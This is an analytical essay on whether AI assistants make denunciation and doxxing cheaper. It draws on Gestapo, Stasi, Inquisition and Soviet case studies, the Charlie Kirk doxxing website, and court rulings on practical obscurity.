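# Do AI assistants make it cheaper to denounce and doxx people?

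## What are denunciation and doxxing, and what do they cost the person who does them?

Denunciation means voluntarily reporting a person to an authority, an employer or a crowd that can punish them. Doxxing, also spelled doxing, means publishing information that identifies or locates a person without their consent, usually so that others will act on it. In *A Little Swine*, the historian Sheila Fitzpatrick mentions states that paid for denunciations as far back as the Roman Empire. In *Doxing*, the philosopher David Douglas (2016) traces the word "doxxing" to the outlaw hackers of the 1990s, who took revenge on someone by "dropping dox", or documents. Both acts require some knowledge of the target, and the person who commits them can lose time, money, friendships or safety. AI assistants, general systems that answer requests in conversation and often search the web, can do some of the research,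 but how much that matters depends on what used to stop people from denouncing and doxxing.

In March 1943 the young German pianist Karlrobert Kreiten was practising in Berlin, in the music room of his mother's friend Ellen Ott-Monecke. He told her that the war was lost and that Hitler was insane. According to Schipperges's *Karlrobert Kreiten*, she repeated the remarks to two neighbours, both functionaries in the Nazi women's organisation, who reported him to the Reich Chamber of Music. Only a second report, to the Propaganda Ministry and the Gestapo, had any effect. Police arrested him in early May, just before a concert in Heidelberg, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Karlrobert Kreiten*. The Plötzensee Memorial Center's *Karlrobert Kreiten* records that the People's Court sentenced him to death on September 3 and that he was hanged four days later.

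The doxxing case followed the assassination of the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A website called "Expose Charlie's Murderers" gathered social media posts that criticised Kirk or seemed to celebrate his death. CNN's *Firing Wave Targets People Over Charlie Kirk Murder Posts* (2025) reported that the site claimed nearly 30,000 submissions and planned a searchable database of names, locations and industries. The administrators denied running a doxxing site, but the posts they published exposed personal details, and harassment and threats followed. Employers fired, suspended, investigated or disciplined more than 600 Americans over comments about the killing, according to Reuters (2025). One was a 37-year-old woman who lost her job within days. She said that her call for prayer was sincere and that she had hoped her post would make her friends reconsider gun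 control. The Reuters figure includes punishments regardless of how the employer learned of the comment, so it does not measure the website's effect.

### Where the terms begin and end

People argue about the word "denunciation" because it sounds like a condemnation of the person who did it. In *Comparative Horrors*, the historian Timothy Garton Ash describes a letter from a German theatre director who objected to the word. Garton Ash had written that a university lecturer in 1950s East Germany "denounced" a friend of his. The director replied that the lecturer's criticism had not been the deciding factor in the friend's dismissal and had not gone to an official body, and that the lecturer was a convinced Communist with nothing to gain.

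Two of those objections fail under the working definition that Fitzpatrick and her co-editor Robert Gellately gave in 1997, in the book Garton Ash was reviewing. They defined a denunciation as a spontaneous communication from a citizen to the state, or to another authority such as a church, that accuses someone of wrongdoing and openly or implicitly calls for punishment. The definition doesn't depend on motive or outcome. French revolutionaries coined *dénonciation* for the selfless unmasking of enemies and kept an older word, *délation*, for the self-interested kind. The director's remaining objection, about who receives the denunciation, has some force if only states and churches count. It has less if the definition includes any receiver (the authority, employer or crowd to which a denunciation goes) with the power to punish. A manager who can dismiss someone has that power, and so, more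 crudely, does a crowd that knows someone's home address.

A denouncer is a private person who acts of their own accord, unlike a recruited informer, whom a police or security service enlists to report regularly, often for pay. The distinction matters when judging what denunciation demands of a person, because an informer has an employer to cover the expenses, while a denouncer has to find the time and the nerve alone.

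Whistleblowing is harder to separate from denunciation. People usually picture a whistleblower as an insider who reports abuses by an organisation or its bosses. Fitzpatrick found many such reports in the Soviet Union, where ordinary citizens wrote to higher authorities about superiors who embezzled, bullied or took bribes. These letters were denunciations by the definition above. Garton Ash called the comparison between Stalinist denouncers and American whistleblowers "a ludicrous piece of pseudo-liberal moral relativism", and the philosopher Judith Shklar argued that informing can be a duty in a democracy with decent courts and immoral under a dictatorship. Fitzpatrick replied that reporting a serial murderer can hardly be virtuous in West Germany and dubious in East Germany. Her example seems to show that the regime alone doesn't determine whether a report is moral. It is safer to use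 "denunciation" for the act itself and to judge each one by what it alleges, whether the allegation is true and what the receiver is likely to do.

Doxxing needs finer division, because publishing a name and publishing an address do different damage. Douglas sorts it by what the target loses:

- Deanonymizing doxxing attaches a real identity to someone who was anonymous or used a pseudonym, and so takes away anonymity.
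- Targeting doxxing reveals details that let others reach the person, such as a home address, and takes away obscurity.
- Delegitimizing doxxing releases intimate material that damages the person's credibility.

Each can contribute to the others. A name makes it easier to find an address, and a damaging story gives strangers a reason to use it. Douglas distinguishes doxxing from gossip by also requiring a verifiable link between one piece of information about a person and another. Telling a friend that a man wore a pink tutu to a funeral is gossip, while publishing the photograph is doxxing. His definition doesn't require malice, and it includes *Newsweek*'s alleged identification of the creator of Bitcoin.

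Denunciation and doxxing overlap, but either can happen without the other. Kreiten's accusers denounced him without publishing anything. Someone who posts a former partner's address without making an accusation is doxxing but not denouncing. A post that names a nurse and her hospital, quotes her, and urges readers to call the hospital does both, since it also denounces her to the public and the hospital. The Kirk website did both too, because a database sorted by name, place and industry is close to a list of employers to call.

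### Seven steps and three kinds of cost

Denunciation and doxxing follow roughly the same steps. Someone notices something, works out who did it, finds out where that person lives or works, gathers proof, writes the report, delivers it and then lives with the consequences. A doxxer publishes the information instead of delivering a report, and may not accuse the person of anything.

Three things determine how hard it is to denounce or dox someone. Search cost is the time, money and skill needed to find out who someone is, where they are and what they have done. Local knowledge is what people learn about one another by living, working or socialising together, and lacking it makes both acts harder. Social friction is the fear of retaliation, the shame and the loss of relationships that make denouncing hard even for someone who knows the facts.

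| Step | Someone who knows the target | A stranger | What governs the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice something | Hears or sees it in person | Comes across a post, photo or video | Local knowledge, for anything said or done in private |
| Identify the person | Already knows the name | May have to put a name to an account or a face | Search cost |
| Locate them | Already knows the home or workplace | Has to find an address or employer | Search cost |
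| Gather proof | Own testimony, other witnesses | Saved posts, public records | Local knowledge or search cost |
| Write the report | Time and some skill with words | The same | Search cost, loosely |
| Deliver it | The receiver may know both parties | Can often send it without meeting anyone | Social friction |
| Live with the consequences | Still meets the target, or the family | Seldom meets either | Social friction |

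Writing takes time and skill, as searching does, so it fits best under search cost.

Denouncing Kreiten took almost none of the work in the search rows. Ott-Monecke heard him in her own home, knew his name and his mother, and needed no proof beyond her word. She had to persist in reporting him, though, because the first recipient did nothing. Authorities depend on people in her position. Bergemann (2017), in *Denunciation and Social Control*, points out that officials cannot find offenders without local knowledge from the public, and that the Gestapo had about one officer for every 10,000 residents.

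Denouncing someone can be dangerous for the denouncer. Fitzpatrick writes that a Soviet citizen who complained about a local boss risked having the higher authorities send the letter back to the boss's own district. According to official legend, the most famous Soviet denouncer, the boy Pavlik Morozov, reported his father, and his relatives murdered him for it. Catriona Kelly, the historian whose book on the affair Fitzpatrick reviews, could not establish that he had denounced his father at all. Her best guess is still that two young villagers, one of them his cousin, killed him out of resentment over his denunciations and a quarrel about a horse harness.

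Strangers have to do the searching, but they usually face no consequences afterwards. In the Kirk affair, some of the later cost fell on those who received the denunciations. Axios' *$2 million and counting paid out in Charlie Kirk settlements* (2026) reported at least $2 million in settlements with people punished for their posts. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group that Axios cites, knew of 14 First Amendment lawsuits in federal court by workers who had lost their jobs over such comments.

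The two obstacles tend to affect different people. People who know the target have a great deal to lose, though they have little to look up. Strangers risk little but have to look everything up, so a tool that only makes searching easier helps them most.

### Practical obscurity

The effort of searching through public information has long helped people keep their secrets. An old conviction, for example, may sit in a county courthouse where anyone could read it but nobody does. This protection is called practical obscurity, and people have it when facts about them are public but too scattered to be worth collecting.

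The US government used the phrase in a dispute over FBI files, and the Supreme Court adopted it in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had asked for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family. A state crime commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures. The FBI released the files on three of them after they died, but withheld the "rap sheet", or summary of arrests and convictions, of the fourth, Charles Medico. The journalists argued that arrests and convictions are public events, so Medico had almost no privacy interest in a list of them.

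The justices disagreed. They saw "a vast difference" between records that might turn up "after a diligent search of courthouse files, county archives, and local police stations" and a computerised summary held in one place. Part of their reasoning was that the government had spent money to prepare and index these files, which showed that the items in them were not freely available in practice. If they had been, nobody would have needed to ask the FBI. The Court concluded that a compilation's power to affect privacy "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within".

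The ruling is narrower than the idea because it interprets only one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the law on what federal agencies must release. The Court expressly set aside the question of when one person can sue another for invading their privacy. The ruling doesn't stop a private citizen from visiting the courthouses and compiling the same list, although in 1989 the expense did.

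Twenty-five years later the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, applied similar reasoning to search engines in the case known as Google Spain. Mario Costeja González had complained that a Google search for his name led to two newspaper pages from 1998 announcing a property auction to recover his social security debts, a matter long since resolved. The Spanish data protection agency let the newspaper keep the pages, since it had published them lawfully, but told Google to remove the links. The court's *Judgment in Case C-131/12* (2014) explains that a search on a name gives any internet user a structured overview of that person's life, built from facts that could otherwise have been connected only with great difficulty, if at all. A search engine may therefore have to drop a link from the results for a name even when the page itself is lawful and stays online. The judgment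 allows for exceptions based on the public's interest in the information, especially when the person plays a role in public life.

The remedy makes the page somewhat harder to find, but only for people who search for the person's name. The page itself is unchanged, and readers can still reach it in other ways.

### What an assistant adds, and how to count its mistakes

Douglas wrote in 2016 that the internet had "effectively democratized dossier building". He thought almost anyone with the desire and the time could compile a dossier, which is a report on one person drawn from many sources. AI most directly affects the time this takes.

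An assistant with web search takes a question in ordinary language, runs searches, reads some of the pages it finds and writes an answer from them. The user then decides what to ask next. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself. Given a goal, it searches, reads and decides what to do next based on what it has found, perhaps for hundreds of steps, until it has a result. The diligent search from courthouse to courthouse that the Supreme Court imagined is this kind of work, at least for records that are online.

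Both kinds of system make mistakes, and a mistake can implicate someone who did nothing. Two measures of a system's accuracy are precision, the share of the names it gives that are right, and recall, the share of all targets that it names correctly.

Suppose ten people each run an anonymous account, and someone asks a system who they are. It names five people and gives no answer for the other accounts. Four of the five names are right, so its precision is 80%. It has correctly identified four of the ten account holders, so its recall is 40%. If the user then insists on a name for every account, and the system gets six right and four wrong, recall rises to 60% and precision falls to 60%. The user has unmasked two more account holders but also has four wrong names instead of one. Recall matters to people who run such accounts, while precision matters to everyone else, because a wrong name can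 belong to somebody who has never heard of the account.

Whether AI leads more people to denounce or doxx others depends on which of the seven steps it has made easier, and whether that step was what held people back. Easier searching makes little difference if most would-be denouncers already have the facts, as Kreiten's accusers did. It matters more if many strangers with a grievance used to give up at the second or third step.

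## How did past denouncers know what they reported?

Karlrobert Kreiten's accusers knew his opinions because he had told one of them, in her music room. Historians can check how typical this was because many case files of the Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret political police, survived the war. The Gestapo usually opened one file per person, and officers often noted how they had learned of the case. Düsseldorf has the largest surviving collection, about 70,000 files, and Würzburg has about 19,000.

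The Gestapo had too few officers to watch many people itself. In *Social Penetration and Police Action*, the historian Klaus-Michael Mallmann reports one officer for every 25,000 people in Prussia in 1935, and one for about every 10,500 in industrial Saxony a year or two later. By January 1944 the force had grown to 31,374, but those officers covered much of occupied Europe as well as Germany. The Düsseldorf office complained in 1935 that a chronic lack of resources made successful work almost impossible.

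### Where the cases came from

The sociologist Reinhard Mann made the first large count of what started Gestapo cases, using a sample of 825 Düsseldorf files (*Politische Penetration und gesellschaftliche Reaktion*, Mann 1979). Reports from the public were the most common source, at 26%. Other police and security bodies accounted for 17%, the Gestapo's own observations and its recruited informers for 15%, and statements made under interrogation for 13%.

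Mann thought the public's real share was at least a third. Local Nazi organisations often passed on what residents had told them, and many files opened with a stock phrase meaning that the office had learned something. When a file gave no further detail, Mann had counted the case among the Gestapo's own observations.

Robert Gellately, Fitzpatrick's co-editor, later studied the Würzburg files on Jews, a group that Mann had left out, and arrived at 57%. The historian Vandana Joshi (2002), in *Verhaltensmuster von Frauen im NS Alltag (1933-1945)*, traces part of the gap to a different way of counting. When a file mentioned only "a confidential source", Gellately assumed that an ordinary citizen had come forward, because he saw no reason for an officer to hide an official source. Joshi thinks this overcounts citizens, because officers seldom named themselves when they had noticed something on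 their own, and some cases came from intercepted mail. In one example, the Vienna Gestapo wrote to Düsseldorf in 1943 about a woman working in a chemist's shop there, whom it classed as Jewish. Joshi reasons that a member of the public who wanted to denounce her would have gone to the Düsseldorf office.

Joshi's sample of 465 Düsseldorf files includes 138 on Jews and on people accused of befriending them. She put files without a clear origin in a separate category.

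| Study | Files sampled | Began with the public | No recorded origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mann | 825 from Düsseldorf, none from the categories for Jews or foreign workers | 26% | 13% |
| Gellately | Würzburg files on Jews | 57% | Counted as coming from the public |
| Joshi | 138 from Düsseldorf on Jews and their friends | 44% | 31% |

If Joshi had counted all her unclear cases as reports from the public, the share of such reports would have risen from 44% to 75%. Half of her files on "race defilement", the Nazi term for sexual relations between Jews and non-Jews, have no clear origin. She also studied only four kinds of case, in which she expected to find denouncers. She left out categories such as passport applications, where she had rarely seen any, so 44% is not the share for all the Düsseldorf files on Jews.

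How often cases came from private denunciations depended heavily on the type of offence. Mallmann cites studies of Lower Franconia, the Saarland, Krefeld and Schleswig-Holstein, in which private denunciations led to 55% to 80% of charges for certain offences. These included race defilement, forbidden contact with foreigners, listening to foreign radio stations, and breaches of the Treachery Law, which punished critical remarks about the state and the Nazi party. In 68 files on Communist Party members, Joshi found that the Gestapo had caught most of them through raids, house searches and informers. The public mainly reported what people said and did in private.

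### Who denounced whom

Most denouncers lived near their targets or dealt with them regularly. Of the 52 denouncers and accomplices Joshi tabulated in the cases involving Jews, 28 were neighbours, nine knew the target through work or business, and five were relatives. The other ten had come across the target in a public place or had no known connection.

Mann's figures support this. He attributed 80 of the 213 public reports in his sample to private conflicts, including 28 disputes between people in the same building and 15 family rows. Others came from workplaces and business rivalries. He also noticed that people seemed to denounce almost exclusively within their own social class, which he thought plausible because most denouncers were close to their targets. The same pattern appeared in occupied France, where, according to an estimate Mallmann cites, people sent three to five million letters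 of denunciation, often against neighbours, colleagues and relatives.

Historians disagree about how often wives denounced their husbands. Joshi found 15 denunciations within families, nearly all by wives, and rarely found a husband denouncing his wife. But she searched for more such cases after finding some in her first batch of files, so her total is weak evidence of how common they were. Bernward Dörner (2001), in *NS-Herrschaft und Denunziation*, doubts that denunciation was a female speciality, even within the family. Women made up only about 16% of those who reported Treachery Law offences in Krefeld and about 25% in the Palatinate.

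Frau Hof, one of the wives Joshi describes (all the names are changed), knew enough to denounce her husband without looking anything up. She reported him in June 1939 after years of beatings. She told the police that he had called Hitler and Göring criminals, that he expected the communists to take over, and that he owned a loaded pistol. Nobody else had heard the remarks. She also knew he hid the gun among the poultry, and she handed it over. The Gestapo concluded that she wanted to be rid of a violent husband and let him off with a warning.

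Other denouncers got their information secondhand. In August 1938 a businessman whom Joshi calls Peter reported his Jewish landlord, Leo, for relations with non-Jewish women. Peter had heard from a couple named Reichmann about a pregnant maid staying in Leo's house. Herr Reichmann could offer the Gestapo little more than suspicion and referred them to his wife, who had worked for Leo after the maid left. She repeated what Leo had told her about the pregnancy, then suggested that they talk to a Frau Neumann, who named several more women. The police did some investigating by going from one acquaintance to the next.

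Some denouncers knew things that a stranger could not have found in any official register. Mallmann describes a judge's wife in Frankfurt who resented how friendly her husband had become with two Jewish girls and wanted the Gestapo to send them away. Neither the Gestapo, the residents' registration office nor the national association of Jews had registered the girls as Jewish. The head of the Gestapo's Jewish section in Frankfurt recalled that his office learned of them only from a spoken report and a telephone call. The office deported them on the next transport.

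Being close to someone also made it easier to lie about them convincingly. In July 1935 an anonymous caller told the Düsseldorf Gestapo that a building worker was hiding a communist leaflet. Officers searched his home that day, found it in a sofa, and arrested him and his wife. Mann recounts that the caller was the wife's lover. He had written the leaflet and hidden it during a visit, hoping to get the husband out of the way, but had not expected the police to arrest her too. He rang again the next day to say he had planted it, and eventually turned himself in. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

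Strangers could most easily denounce people whom the state had already made identifiable. Helene Schwärzel recognised Carl Goerdeler, a leader of the July 1944 plot against Hitler, in a country inn while he was on the run and his picture was on wanted posters. From September 1941 the regime forced Jews to wear a yellow star, so passers-by and fellow shoppers could tell they were Jewish without knowing them. Joshi found that women in particular reported Jews they had noticed in the street or in shops.

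### Did German society police itself?

Gellately concluded from the files that German society had policed itself, while the Gestapo mostly reacted to what people reported. Mallmann largely agrees, and suggests that the idea of a "self-surveilling society" should supplement, or perhaps replace, the idea of an all-controlling state. He and Gerhard Paul, another historian of the Gestapo, have described it as understaffed, over-bureaucratic and unable to keep up with everyone it considered an enemy.

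Dörner objects to all three, arguing that the archives mislead historians. The police could hardly have discovered a critical remark unless someone reported it, so nearly every file on such remarks begins with a denunciation. A historian who reads hundreds of these files can easily come to believe that nearly everyone was a denouncer.

Dörner's main evidence is an almost complete national count for 1937, when Gestapo offices registered 17,168 reports under the Treachery Law. Germany had nearly 68 million people at the time, so there was about one report for every 4,000 people. Mallmann uses the same number to show how willing people were to inform, while Dörner compares it with the hundreds of thousands of punishable remarks that, he says, nobody reported. Dörner's comparison seems better, because almost any grumble about the government could count as an offence. But his figure for unreported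 remarks is an estimate, since nobody could have counted them.

Dörner also objects that the reports depended on the regime's power. It made ordinary talk a crime within days of taking office, and without that change most of these reports would have been idle gossip. He adds that comparing the number of officers with the number of inhabitants understates the Gestapo's reach, because every public authority and party organisation had to pass on signs of hostility to the regime. Mann's data support this. A third of the public's reports reached the Düsseldorf Gestapo through local Nazi organisations, and about half were oral. Someone could denounce a neighbour by mentioning something to the man collecting for a Nazi charity. Dörner also points out that the Gestapo pursued the murder of Europe's Jews with devastating effectiveness, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its officials were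 bumbling.

The historian Eric Johnson, as Joshi summarises him, took a position between the two. He argued that the Gestapo waited for denunciations mostly in minor cases, and that it acted on its own initiative against communists, Jews and other groups the regime had singled out, using forced confessions, raids, paid informers and old police registers. Joshi's files support him on the communists. She disagrees about the Jews, because many of her cases involved a hidden identity or a love affair that the police could hardly have discovered by themselves. Her count of 61 cases from the public and 34 from the Gestapo's own work supports her view, although she had picked categories likely to contain denouncers.

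Gellately himself acknowledged in *Denunciations and Nazi Germany* that the new findings forced historians to rethink what they meant by willingness, consent and support under a dictatorship. The dispute is mainly about responsibility and how many people took part. There is much less disagreement about where the knowledge came from. Dörner accepts that the authorities could hardly have prosecuted many of these offences without reports from the public.

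### Buying knowledge that nobody volunteered

Volunteer denouncers were little help against people who took care to hide. Underground groups kept their plans from neighbours and colleagues, so denouncers usually noticed them only when they acted in public. A caretaker at the University of Munich, for example, saw members of the White Rose, a student resistance group, throwing leaflets into the atrium.

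The Gestapo recruited informers to get inside such groups. Mallmann found that almost all of them already belonged to the circle the Gestapo wanted to watch, and that others trusted them because of their past. Heinrich Müller, who later ran the Gestapo, warned colleagues in 1937 that their work against the communists would stall without informers. He wanted his officers to consider every arrested communist a possible recruit.

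Running informers took effort, and the results were patchy. Gestapo officers recruited some by threatening them with detention and others by offering money, spirits, cigarettes or, for labourers from Eastern Europe, bread coupons. The Nuremberg-Fürth office had only 80 to 100 informers in 1943 and 1944 for a region of 2.7 million people. Frankfurt had about 100, and Saarbrücken had 50 in 1939. In all three places, Gestapo officers outnumbered informers.

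Some recruits made up accusations so they would keep getting paid. Others became informers to stay out of custody and then told the police as little as they could. In 1942 the Düsseldorf office complained of a "frightening dearth" of reports, and no informer penetrated the communists' wartime network in Thuringia. Even so, Mallmann writes that informers broke most resistance groups, and that a few were generally enough because they knew the group's members and habits so well.

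East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, used the same method on a far larger scale. Hundreds of thousands of citizens served as "informal collaborators" over the years, according to Stasi archives opened after 1989. At the end, the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and well over 100,000 informers. At the Nuremberg office's rate, a country of East Germany's size would have had 500 or 600 informers.

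Each Stasi informer took a lot of work. An officer looked into a candidate's life, found a reason for them to cooperate and usually obtained a written pledge and agreed on a cover name. The two then met regularly, often in a private flat the Stasi could use, and somebody had to write up and file what the informer said. The Stasi did this to learn things that the informer picked up without effort as a colleague, friend or member of the same congregation. Its payroll gives some idea of how much a state spends to get local knowledge when it recruits informers instead of waiting for volunteers.

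### The denunciations that left no file

In the cases that Mann and Joshi describe, the denouncer hardly ever had to find out who someone was or where they lived. A wife, a lodger or a neighbour already knew or could easily find out, and what they reported was mostly something they had seen, heard or picked up as gossip. The files are strong evidence for this, because the pattern holds across different offences and doesn't depend on how a historian classifies the unclear cases. But about 30% of the Düsseldorf files are missing, and party offices dismissed some reports before the Gestapo saw them. Anonymous denouncers also made eight of the 61 public reports in Joshi's sample on Jews and seven of Mann's 213, and nobody can say how they knew their targets.

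The difficulty of identifying strangers may still have prevented some denunciations. Suppose a train passenger overhears a man he has never seen before telling a joke about Hitler. Unless he can have the man stopped on the spot, he has no name to give the police, and no file is created. Neighbours may fill the archives partly because people like this passenger had to give up. We can't tell from the files which strangers didn't care and which cared but couldn't identify the person. An easier way to find names might have helped the passenger, though it would have made no difference to Frau Hof.

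Another, probably much larger group is also missing from the archives, the people who heard a remark and didn't report it. Most of the unreported remarks Dörner has in mind were made to somebody, and in a kitchen, an office or a local pub, the listener usually knew the speaker's name and where to find him, which was all a denunciation required. Dörner mentions sympathy with the speaker and fear of revenge among the reasons these listeners kept quiet.

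## What held people back from denouncing, and what moved them?

Sympathy and fear of revenge affect people's decisions about reporting well beyond Nazi Germany. In The Wire's interview *See Something, Say Something*, the sociologist Patrick Bergemann explained that the choice to report depends only partly on the offence, and also on people's loyalties and whether they expect the authorities and those around them to reward them or retaliate. He had earlier compared the denunciations people made under pressure with those they made freely.

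### Denouncing under pressure and by choice

Bergemann distinguishes a coercion model from a volunteer model. Under coercion, the authorities threaten people who stay silent or reward people who talk, so denouncers think mainly about what the authorities want to hear. Volunteers get nothing directly from the authorities. They gain by hurting someone they dislike or getting ahead of a rival, so Bergemann expected them to denounce mostly people they knew well, who lived nearby and had a similar social position.

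The Spanish Inquisition used both approaches. Its inquisitors travelled from village to village looking for *conversos*, Jewish converts to Christianity and their descendants, who secretly kept Jewish practices. Until 1500 they began each visit with an Edict of Grace, which usually gave people 30 days to come forward. It promised that those who told everything they knew, about themselves and others, would escape trial and the stake. The tribunal in Valencia convicted 99.4% of the people it tried between 1478 and 1530, so the threat was serious. Despite the promise, 88% of those who cooperated there later stood trial. Once people knew this, the Inquisition switched to an Edict of Faith, which still called for denunciations but offered no protection.

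Bergemann coded 554 complaints that notaries recorded in the diocese of Soria and Burgo de Osma between 1486 and 1502. He left out 86 by Jewish denouncers, whom the edict had never threatened. Of the remaining 468, 171 dated from before 1500 and 297 from 1500 onwards.

His Russian data consist of 411 denunciations from 1613 to 1649, under the first Romanov tsars. A rule called the Sovereign's Word and Deed obliged everyone to report treasonable talk or acts, although in practice people who kept quiet showed no fear of punishment. Bergemann considers the 234 reports made by free people voluntary. The other 177 came from prisoners, or from people whom officials were arresting or beating. They hoped a denunciation would get them released, or at least interrupt the beating.

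| Share of denouncers who accused | Spain before 1500 (pressure) | Spain from 1500 (no pressure) | Russian prisoners (pressure) | Free Russians (no pressure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from the same village (Spain) or region (Russia) | 48% | 63% | 81% | 88% |
| Someone they knew closely | 27% | 51% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Someone of the same sex (Spain) or social category (Russia) | 68% | 80% | 35% | 45% |
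| More than one person | 23% | 13% | 18% | 3% |

All the differences are in the direction Bergemann expected, though the Russian ones for region and social category could be due to chance. "Knew closely" covers people who worked together, talked directly or visited each other's homes. Relatives appear in only nine of the Spanish cases.

The accusations also changed. Before 1500, 46% of the Spanish denunciations concerned Jewish practices, which the inquisitors most wanted to hear about, and 25% named someone who had died. Afterwards, those shares fell to 27% and 5%. Naming a dead neighbour was a fairly painless way to seem helpful, but it did little to hurt a living rival.

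In the Spanish comparison, inquisitors may have collected years of gossip about dead or distant people when they first came to a district, regardless of what they promised in return. Some of the change after 1500 could simply mean that these stories had run out. Bergemann also has to infer from studies of other towns that most of the remaining denouncers were conversos. The Russian comparison avoids the timing problem because prisoners and free people made their reports in the same years, but prisoners may already have been more willing to lie. Since the two comparisons have different flaws and similar results, I find the general pattern fairly convincing.

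Volunteers weren't especially honest either. Russian investigators judged 28% of free people's denunciations false, compared with 74% of prisoners'. Nearly a third of the prisoners never named anyone. Among the denouncers who admitted lying, 18% of the free people and 2% of the prisoners gave spite as a reason.

Pressure to denounce can also spread from one person to the next. *Endogenous dynamics of denunciation*, by Estévez, Salihović and Sgourev, studies a trial of Waldensians, a Christian movement that the medieval Church treated as heretical. It describes people denouncing others in response to growing pressure, and each denunciation then increasing the pressure on the denouncer's contacts.

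Bergemann (2019), in *Judge Thy Neighbor*, added Nazi Germany as a third case and again concluded that personal resentments and grudges often drive denunciation when the authorities offer no incentives. The many quarrels between neighbours of the same class in the Gestapo files are consistent with this. Volunteer denouncers also save the authorities work. In his earlier article, Bergemann contrasts the thinly staffed Gestapo with the Soviet secret police, which relied more on coercion and had about one officer for every 500 residents. He concedes that the Soviet force must have been large for other reasons too, but argues that authorities control people most effectively when they let denouncers choose their own targets.

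### The risk of retaliation

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that fear of retaliation limits denunciation much more than any shortage of motives. Even a fairly harmonious village has a few people with scores to settle, but the person they denounce may have friends on the other side. One Greek villager told Kalyvas that he had never reported the leftists who caused his uncle's death because partisans were still roaming around the village and "you did not know what could happen to you".

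Few people are willing to kill someone themselves, so the victim's relatives usually take revenge by "counterdenunciation", reporting the denouncer to the rival army so that it will do the killing. This works only if the rival army is close enough to receive the report and strong enough to act on it.

Kalyvas uses a simple model of the decision. Let *x* be the satisfaction a villager would get from a rival's death, *y* the loss from the villager's own death, and *q* the probability that the victim's family can take revenge. The villager denounces if *q* is less than *x* divided by *y*. In his example, *x* is 33 and *y* is 100, so people denounce when the chance of retaliation is below 33%. That chance falls as the denouncer's side gains control, because that side can then protect its supporters and keep the other side out.

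How much control each side has therefore affects both what villagers report and whether anyone acts on it:

- When the two sides are equally strong, many people quietly help one or both of them, but hardly anyone names a neighbour. Either side could avenge the victim.
- When one side dominates but the other can still get in, denouncers are fairly safe. There are real collaborators to report, and the dominant side needs help finding them because it can't watch everybody.
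- When one side has complete control, denouncing is safest, but few people risk working for an absent enemy. The authorities can watch the population directly and assume that most accusations are false. If they keep ignoring them, people eventually stop making them.

Denunciations that lead to killings should therefore be most common where control is strong but incomplete. Kalyvas calls this counterintuitive because it means the most fiercely contested villages should be relatively peaceful for civilians.

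The last part of the argument doesn't transfer well to a dictatorship in peacetime. Before the war, the Nazi regime had no rival army contesting its territory, but people kept reporting private grumbling and the Gestapo kept acting on it. The regime wanted to punish talk as well as find enemy agents, so such reports were still useful when it had complete control. Kalyvas distinguishes state terror from violence in civil wars. His point about retaliation applies more widely, since a person with a grudge is more likely to act on it if the target's friends can't retaliate.

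Retaliation can deter denouncers only if the victim's family also knows whom to blame, and in a small community they often do. Kalyvas describes a Greek village where the Germans brought a hooded informer to pick out members of the resistance. So many villagers recognised him that he had to take the hood off. A personal motive makes the denouncer even easier to identify, because the family knows who had quarrelled with the victim.

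### What Soviet denouncers wanted

Soviet citizens under Stalin denounced one another for many reasons. Kalyvas quotes Fitzpatrick's account, in which people hoped to disgrace a professional rival, evict a neighbour from a crowded flat or punish a former spouse. Workers who complained about corrupt bosses wanted them fired. Fitzpatrick also describes "loyalty" denunciations by Communists. Some sincerely suspected their comrades of heresy, while others had noticed that calling a person an "enemy of the people" was a good way to get rid of them. The sociologist Jan Gross, whom she cites, called this a "privatisation" of the state, because people could use its power to settle their own disputes.

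Housing was one of the main things people fought over. Several families often shared a flat, and Scherbakova (2001), in *Die Denunziation in der Sowjetunion und im postsowjetischen Rußland*, describes struggles over every square metre. Colgate University's *Video Tours* of Soviet communal apartments includes a denunciation that a resident sent to foreign consulates to stop a neighbour from going abroad. In another case, residents signed a joint petition to defend a neighbour they expected someone else in the flat to denounce.

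People who denounced a neighbour to get the neighbour's room usually didn't get it. Between August 1937 and February 1938 the authorities confiscated 7,517 rooms in Moscow, and 4,327 of them went to the NKVD, the secret police. Scherbakova found that denouncers received no material reward, although the hope of one could still have prompted them to write.

Others acted out of belief. In the 1920s and 1930s, convinced Communists denounced people openly in newspapers and at meetings, or wrote to party offices. A few reported a husband or their own children. Scherbakova thinks that many were sincere, and that some saw their mistake only after the police arrested them too.

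She considers fear the most important motive. From 1927 the criminal code punished people who failed to report counterrevolutionary offences. Almost everyone also had something to hide, such as a middle-class background, an arrested relative or a contact abroad. Not Even Past, in a review of Fitzpatrick's *Everyday Stalinism*, describes how people denounced others pre-emptively to protect themselves and to get rid of personal enemies. Denouncing others gave poor protection, since the police arrested many denouncers in 1937.

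Nobody knows how common each motive was. Scherbakova doubts that historians can work out what share of denunciations came from personal malice, and letter writers had reason to present a grudge as patriotism. There may also have been fewer volunteers than people remember. At the height of the terror, when the police arrested more than 1.6 million people, the NKVD chief Nikolai Yezhov asked for regular figures on how many enemies had been caught with help from ordinary citizens. He wanted to show Stalin that the whole nation was helping, but the numbers were so low that he soon stopped asking. Scherbakova writes that when people blamed a 1937 arrest on a false denunciation, interrogators had usually beaten the name out of another prisoner. Many victims found it easier to blame a wicked acquaintance than the system.

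### Names, witnesses and penalties

Denouncing someone could be dangerous for the denouncer as well as the target. Officials in Romanov Russia interrogated both, sometimes together. According to Bergemann, they could also jail either one during the investigation, or torture anyone they suspected of withholding information. They rarely tortured denouncers who answered every question. False reports were such a nuisance that the Law Code of 1649 devoted three articles to punishing them. People kept denouncing others anyway, which suggests that some had a great deal to gain.

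Asking denouncers to sign their names or testify in public discourages lies, but it also discourages true reports. The Spanish inquisitors chose secrecy, and never told defendants exactly when or where the alleged offence took place, in case this revealed who had reported it. This made it very difficult for innocent people to defend themselves. Kalyvas recounts that American commanders in the Iraqi city of Tal Afar, who had a list of 1,400 suspected insurgents, considered asking local sheikhs to check the names, but gave up the idea because few sheikhs would confirm or deny anything in front of other Iraqis.

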